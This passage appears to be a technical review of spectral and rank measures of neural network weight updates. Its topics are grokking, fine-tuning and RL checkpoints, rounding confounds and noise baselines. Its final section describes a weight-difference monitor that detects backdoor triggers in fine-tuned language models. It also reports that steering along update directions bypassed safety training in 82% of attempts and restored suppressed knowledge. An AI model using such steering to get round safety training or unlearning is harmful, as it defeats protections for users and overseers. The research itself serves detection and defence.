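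A sweep over several weight decay values is a better design. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) trained 20 transformers at five values from 0 to 2. The runs that grokked had a decay of 1 or more, and among them, those with stronger decay tended to generalize earlier. A spectral measure different from Xu's peaked around when generalization began. Applying Xu's measurements to such a sweep would show whether the gap closes gradually as decay increases or only when a network groks.

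### Spectral entropy of the representations

One can also look for concentration in the activations, which weight decay affects less directly. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, ran a fixed set of inputs through a one-layer transformer and computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering its last layer. They took the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total, as in the entropy measures of rank, and divided it by its maximum. This normalized spectral entropy is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change it, so unlike Xu's gap, it can't fall just because everything shrank by the same factor.

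In all 10 runs on modular arithmetic, the entropy fell below about 0.61 before test accuracy reached 99%, on average 1,020 steps earlier. The weight norm grew first and levelled off before the entropy fell. The threshold was 0.655 for permutations of five objects, so a threshold from one task does not carry over directly to another.

Truong and colleagues also intervened by mixing the representations during training, which kept the entropy from falling and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to match the norms of normal runs, the delay was about 8,300 steps, so a difference in norm does not explain the delay. This is a stronger test than Xu's comparison of runs with and without weight decay, because it changes the representation and controls for the size of the weights. But mixing representations probably interferes with learning in other ways, which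 may cause part of the delay.

A fall in entropy is not sufficient for grokking either. In fully connected networks, the researchers saw the entropy collapse without any later generalization.

Concentration in the weights can come much later than concentration in the activations. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix in networks that grokked modular arithmetic, and found that it kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after generalization. In fully connected networks, the rank at the time of grokking was three to five times its final value. Two fully connected networks had almost the same rank at that point, 46 and 48, but the rank later fell to about 12 in one and only to about 42 in the other, which had only partly generalized.

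A transformer without layer normalization had completed 87% of this fall by the time of grokking. Adding layer normalization alone reduced that share to 25%. An architectural choice can therefore move spectral compression from mostly before grokking to mostly after it, which is another possible reason for the different timings in Xu's experiments.

Truong also found that the rank can level off and then fall again much later, as the weight norm roughly doubles. Comparing the final ranks of two networks therefore requires training each until both its rank and its weight norm have stopped changing.

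## Reading update spectra after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The grokking networks all started from random weights. Comparisons of large language model checkpoints more often start from a pretrained model, so W_0 already contains useful features and the update is usually small. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains such a model on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and many papers group it with RL.

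### What a pretrained starting point changes

The relative distance is often only a few percent. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured thirteen pairs of released checkpoints. Seven instruction-tuned models had moved 1–13% from their base models. In OLMo 2 1B, the DPO and RL stages each moved the weights by less than 0.5%. Three models with much more training on code or mathematics had moved 89–156%.

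When training starts from pretrained weights, the random-matrix baseline applies only to the update, not to W_t. A kernel that stays close to its initial value then means that the model still uses its pretrained features, not random ones.

Weight decay matters much less. With a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in RL, and PyTorch's default decay of 0.01, it shrinks the weights by only 0.003% over 3,000 steps (own calculation).

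Rounding becomes the main confound instead. Most released checkpoints use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so the saved weight doesn't change until the true weight has moved by 0.00006. With Adam at the same learning rate, this takes about 60 steps if they all go in the same direction, or about 3,700 if their directions are random (own calculations).

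Many training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps add up even if they don't show in the saved checkpoint. If the run keeps its weights in bf16, rounding erases each small step before the next one, so they can't add up. This happened in Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, where 77–98% of the weights never changed.

An update may also be computed from the wrong base model. Altaf found that the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its base model and 0.995 with a separate mid-training checkpoint, its real parent. The difference between the SFT model and the main release had nearly the same stable rank as the real update, so the spectrum did not reveal the mismatch. One should compute the cosine similarity before any singular values.

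### Nearly full rank, or rank one?

Two 2025 papers seem to disagree about how many directions RL changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, covering seven algorithms and ten models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged to within 0.00001, compared with 6–15% for SFT. Yet in the four models for which the paper lists ranks, the update matrices averaged 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

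Sparsity and rank are separate properties. A 1,024-by-1,024 diagonal matrix can have full rank with only 0.1% of its entries nonzero, while a matrix of all ones has rank one. Scattered changes almost always give a high rank, so a rank at 99% of the maximum is weak evidence about how the update is organized.

The researchers also repeated two runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. Training these weights alone reproduced the improvement and scored slightly higher on average than full training, with 41.9 against 40.3 after DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 after PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps.

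Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, described the updates very differently. They studied models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained on mathematics with RL algorithms such as PPO, GRPO and DAPO. For each weight matrix, they scaled the leading piece σuvᵀ of the update up to the norm of the full update, then added only that piece to the base model.

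On average, the resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The next table compares training methods on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. "Online" distillation trains a model on its own samples, and "offline" distillation trains it on samples from another model.

| Training | Average update norm | Leading direction's share of the norm | Accuracy relative to the full update |
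|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO (RL) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

The enlargement makes these results harder to interpret. If the leading direction holds 19.3% of the norm, it becomes about 5 times larger than it was in the trained model, and for SFT the factor is 13 (own calculations). The experiment shows that this direction can produce the improvement when amplified, but it doesn't show that the direction did so at its actual strength. Other directions with large singular values also raised accuracy substantially when the researchers tested them alone.

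Amplification may also explain part of the contrast with SFT. Accuracy in the table falls with each increase in the update norm, but it doesn't follow the leading direction's share. An SFT update is about 1,000 times larger than a DAPO update, and putting all of its norm into one direction could damage the model.

The accuracies support this. After 5% of its DAPO training, Qwen3-8B already scored 77% of its final MATH-500 accuracy (own calculation), so a relative accuracy of 2.5% probably means that the edited SFT model had lost some of the base model's abilities. But amplification can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT model still reached only 47% with the top 90% of directions, which need almost no enlargement.

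### Does the leading direction evolve predictably?

Cai and colleagues also report that the leading direction evolves almost linearly during RL. For each matrix, they collected the output direction u at every checkpoint and used partial least squares to find the single combination of its entries that best tracked the model's accuracy. On average, this combination explained 91.4% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.914).

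A high R² is almost guaranteed here because there are far more entries than checkpoints. For T unrelated random vectors with d entries each, the same fit gives an R² of about d/(d + T). For a direction with 4,096 entries, that is 0.98 with 100 checkpoints and 0.91 with 400 (own calculations). The reported R² is therefore weak evidence of linear dynamics. The smooth paths in the two-dimensional plots are also weak evidence, because successive accumulated updates share most of their history.

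Extrapolation is a better test because it can fail. Using only checkpoints from the first 40% of training, the researchers predicted the rank-one update that should give full accuracy and added it to the Qwen3-8B base model. The next table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Algorithm | At 40% of training | Extrapolated from there | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
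| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The leading direction at 40% of training was thus already useful, and extending it recovered much of the later gain. The fit used accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, but scores also rose on the others. A good control would enlarge the whole update from the same checkpoint by various factors. If that works equally well, the prediction depends on the overall direction of training, not on a special rank-one part.

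### What a noise baseline resolves

The two descriptions can both be true. In the DAPO example, the leading direction accounts for 19.3% of the norm but only 3.7% of the energy (the squared norm). The other directions hold the remaining 96%, so the update can have full rank. The leading direction's share is still far above noise, since it would be about 0.1% of the energy in a 4,096-by-4,096 Gaussian matrix (own calculations, assuming the 19.3% is a share of the Frobenius norm).

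In an October 2026 paper, Altaf makes this comparison systematically. He fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, with 32-bit weights and no weight decay. The noise baseline was the difference between two independent random initializations of the same model. For released checkpoints, the baseline for each weight matrix was one Gaussian matrix of the same shape.

The next table gives each measure for the SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, as a fraction of the maximum rank. The participation ratio, 1/Σp², where p are the energy shares, is a smooth count that depends less on the largest singular value than stable rank does.

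| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions with at least 1% of the largest singular value | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank, unsquared | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90%-energy count | 0.541 | 0.716 | 25% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 50% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The same matrix looks almost random by the first measure and highly concentrated by the last. It has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail still holds most of the energy. The result doesn't depend on one outlier, since removing the top direction left a stable rank of 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise. All thirteen released pairs also had stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than noise.

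Mukherjee and colleagues' 99% is a count of the first kind, and even pure noise would reach it, so it can't rule out strong leading directions. The noise baseline doesn't confirm that one direction accounts for the gain from RL either, because Altaf examined only one RL update, the last stage of OLMo 2 1B. In that update, 52% of the entries were exactly zero, and only 3% of the singular values exceeded the largest that rounding alone could produce. Its stable rank was far below that of noise, but Altaf draws no conclusion about RL from it.

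### Concentration does not identify what the model learned

Exceeding the noise baseline is a weak test, so Altaf compared SFT with fine-tuning on other data, using the same optimizer and number of training tokens. For Qwen, the stable rank was 0.097 after training on instructions, 0.093 on Wikipedia and 0.094 on code. Wikipedia text with its words in random order gave the most concentrated update, at 0.042, although it contained little to learn beyond word frequencies. The shuffled text also gave the most concentrated update for SmolLM2. Altaf has no explanation for this.

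A second control repeated a DPO run after swapping the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, so the labels no longer indicated which answers were better. On new pairs, the normal model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, about chance. Their updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055. So a concentrated update can form even when the model learns no consistent preference.

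The directions were more informative than the shape. Altaf compared the spaces spanned by the top 16 output directions, where 1 means identical spaces and random ones score 0.02–0.04:

| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seed | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Instructions, Wikipedia and code with one another | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |

Even runs on different data overlap several times more than random spaces, so overlap above chance may only reflect directions that fine-tuning generally uses in that model. Overlap also ignores sign, and it was 0.28 between two normal DPO runs and 0.27 between a normal run and the swapped control, although swapping a pair reverses what it teaches.

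The ordinary cosine between updates keeps the sign, and it did separate them, at 0.084 and 0.040. The control had a cosine of 0.001 with a second seed of normal DPO. The runs shared different amounts of training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of learning the preferences, but they are a reason to report the signed cosine alongside any overlap of leading directions.

### Why the spectrum of the full weights misses the update

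Measuring W_t instead of W_t − W_0 hides most of this. Adding an update to a matrix changes each singular value by at most the update's spectral norm, so a small update barely changes the large singular values. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that post-training hardly changed the effective rank of the full weights, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial.

Altaf tested that reading with random updates of the same size. In Qwen3-0.6B, real post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13% and a random update changed it by 0.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, told them apart immediately:

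| Weights | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model plus random update | 4–6% |
| Base model plus real update (the instruction-tuned model) | 64.5% |

Effective rank can therefore stay almost unchanged whether the model improves or is ruined. One of the random updates had exactly the same singular values as the real update but random directions, and accuracy still fell to 5.8%, so the spectrum alone can't distinguish a useful change from a destructive one of the same size.

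Altaf also edited the real update to see which parts mattered. Removing the weakest 17% of its directions, which held 1.1% of the energy, did not measurably change performance on 300 GSM8K problems. In Cai and colleagues' SFT experiment, by contrast, keeping 90% of the directions lost more than half the accuracy. The models and tasks differ, and neither paper explains the gap.

Shrinking the whole update to about 75% of its size raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points. The same change seemed to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by about 3 points, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Since size alone can change performance this much, any test that keeps only selected directions of the update needs to compare the result with the full update scaled to the same norm.

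### Where reinforcement learning moves the weights

The leading directions of the update may differ from those of the pretrained matrix. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that RL avoids the pretrained matrix's strongest directions, while SFT targets them.

They first repeated the sparsity measurement with a tolerance proportional to each weight, which is equivalent to checking whether the two stored bf16 values are identical. After RL, 36–92% of weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate removed most of the RL sparsity. Much of that sparsity therefore came from updates too small for bf16 to record, not from weights that received no gradient.

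Across five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms, the positions of the visible changes still overlapped more than expected by chance. In one block, the positions changed by both runs in a pair made up 55–60% of all positions that either run changed, compared with 37–47% for random sets of the same size.

To locate these changes relative to the pretrained structure, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each W_0 from its k leading singular directions and marked the largest entries of the result as **principal weights**. They then computed

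overlap = changed weights that are principal / all changed weights

If a fraction α of the weights is principal, random changes give an overlap of α with them. RL updates consistently overlapped less than this with the principal weights, and more than chance with the weights that were smallest in W_0.

Rounding could produce the same pattern. A stored weight of 0.005 changes once an update reaches about 0.000015, but a weight of 0.1 needs about 0.00024, 16 times as much (own calculations). Principal weights tend to be large, so even an update of equal size everywhere would seem to avoid them. When the researchers excluded small weights from the principal set, the overlap fell further, but rounding also hides more changes in the larger weights that remained. Comparing principal and other weights of equal magnitude, or using 32-bit checkpoints, would distinguish the two explanations.

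The overlap test can't establish the claim about SFT either. In one SFT model, 99.4% of the weights had changed. If half of all weights are principal, the overlap must be between 49.7% and 50.3% (own calculation), no matter where the largest changes are. Zhu and colleagues partly rely on earlier work in which fine-tuning principal weights worked well for SFT.

They also found that RL rotated the leading singular directions of W_0 much less than SFT did and barely changed its singular values. Smaller updates would have these effects whatever the training method. One of the comparisons matched the models' mathematical performance, but their updates could still differ in size.

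Experiments that train only some of the weights give stronger evidence, because their results don't depend on which changes survive rounding. When RL trained only the principal half of the weights, the model's outputs moved away from the base model's unusually slowly and accuracy was lower. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed full training. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

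However, the weights that normally change may not be special. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, in *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR*, trained a random 1% of the weights and matched or exceeded full RL training in three models and two task domains. The subnetwork in Mukherjee and colleagues' restricted runs was sufficient, but many others might have been too, so its location is weak evidence about where the model stores what it learned.

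### Monitoring behaviour along the leading directions

To connect an update direction with a behaviour, one can check when the model's activations point along it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned this into a monitor for fine-tuned language models that needs no access to their fine-tuning data:

1. Subtract the base model's weights and find the singular directions of the difference. The method uses the two matrices in each layer that write the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks.
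2. Keep the top 20 output directions u from each matrix, or 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary inputs through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms should become rarer as the monitor sees more inputs. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum along a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, this bound reaches 1% after 256,000 inputs (own calculation). The real rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often falls outside the range along several directions at once.

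The main test used models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. These models were trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or RL with poisoned feedback. A second test used models trained to suppress knowledge of a topic ("unlearning") and checked whether the monitor recognized questions about that topic.

| Models | Inputs to detect | Detection rate |
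|---|---|---|
| Nine backdoor set-ups | Prompts with the trigger | 93–100%, with false alarms below 1% |
| Three unlearned models | Questions on the suppressed topic | 36–95%, with low false-alarm rates |

The backdoor results are good evidence that the leading part of an update can contain a specific learned behaviour. The link is weaker for the broader changes made by unlearning. Detection also doesn't show that the first direction is the important one, since the detector can flag a model based on any of more than a thousand directions. In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a rank-one summary would have discarded it.

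A detector in that model might respond to harmful requests instead of the trigger, so Zhong and Raghunathan paired 313 harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording. The twelfth direction responded to the trigger in both groups. A probe built from cheerful and abusive sentences separated harmful from harmless prompts but couldn't cleanly identify the trigger.

Steering along these directions partly restored dangerous knowledge that one model had been trained to suppress, and bypassed another model's safety training in 82% of attempts. This is causal evidence that the directions affect behaviour. The pretrained model already had the suppressed knowledge, so fine-tuning may only have changed access to it.

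The method also found unexpected themes in ordinary instruction-tuned models, including emoji use and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check such findings against it, and they found relevant examples. Matching a direction to its training data is much more specific evidence than a large singular value.

Subtracting the base model's weights made detection more reliable. When the researchers used the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights themselves, detection was perfect for some models and near chance for others.
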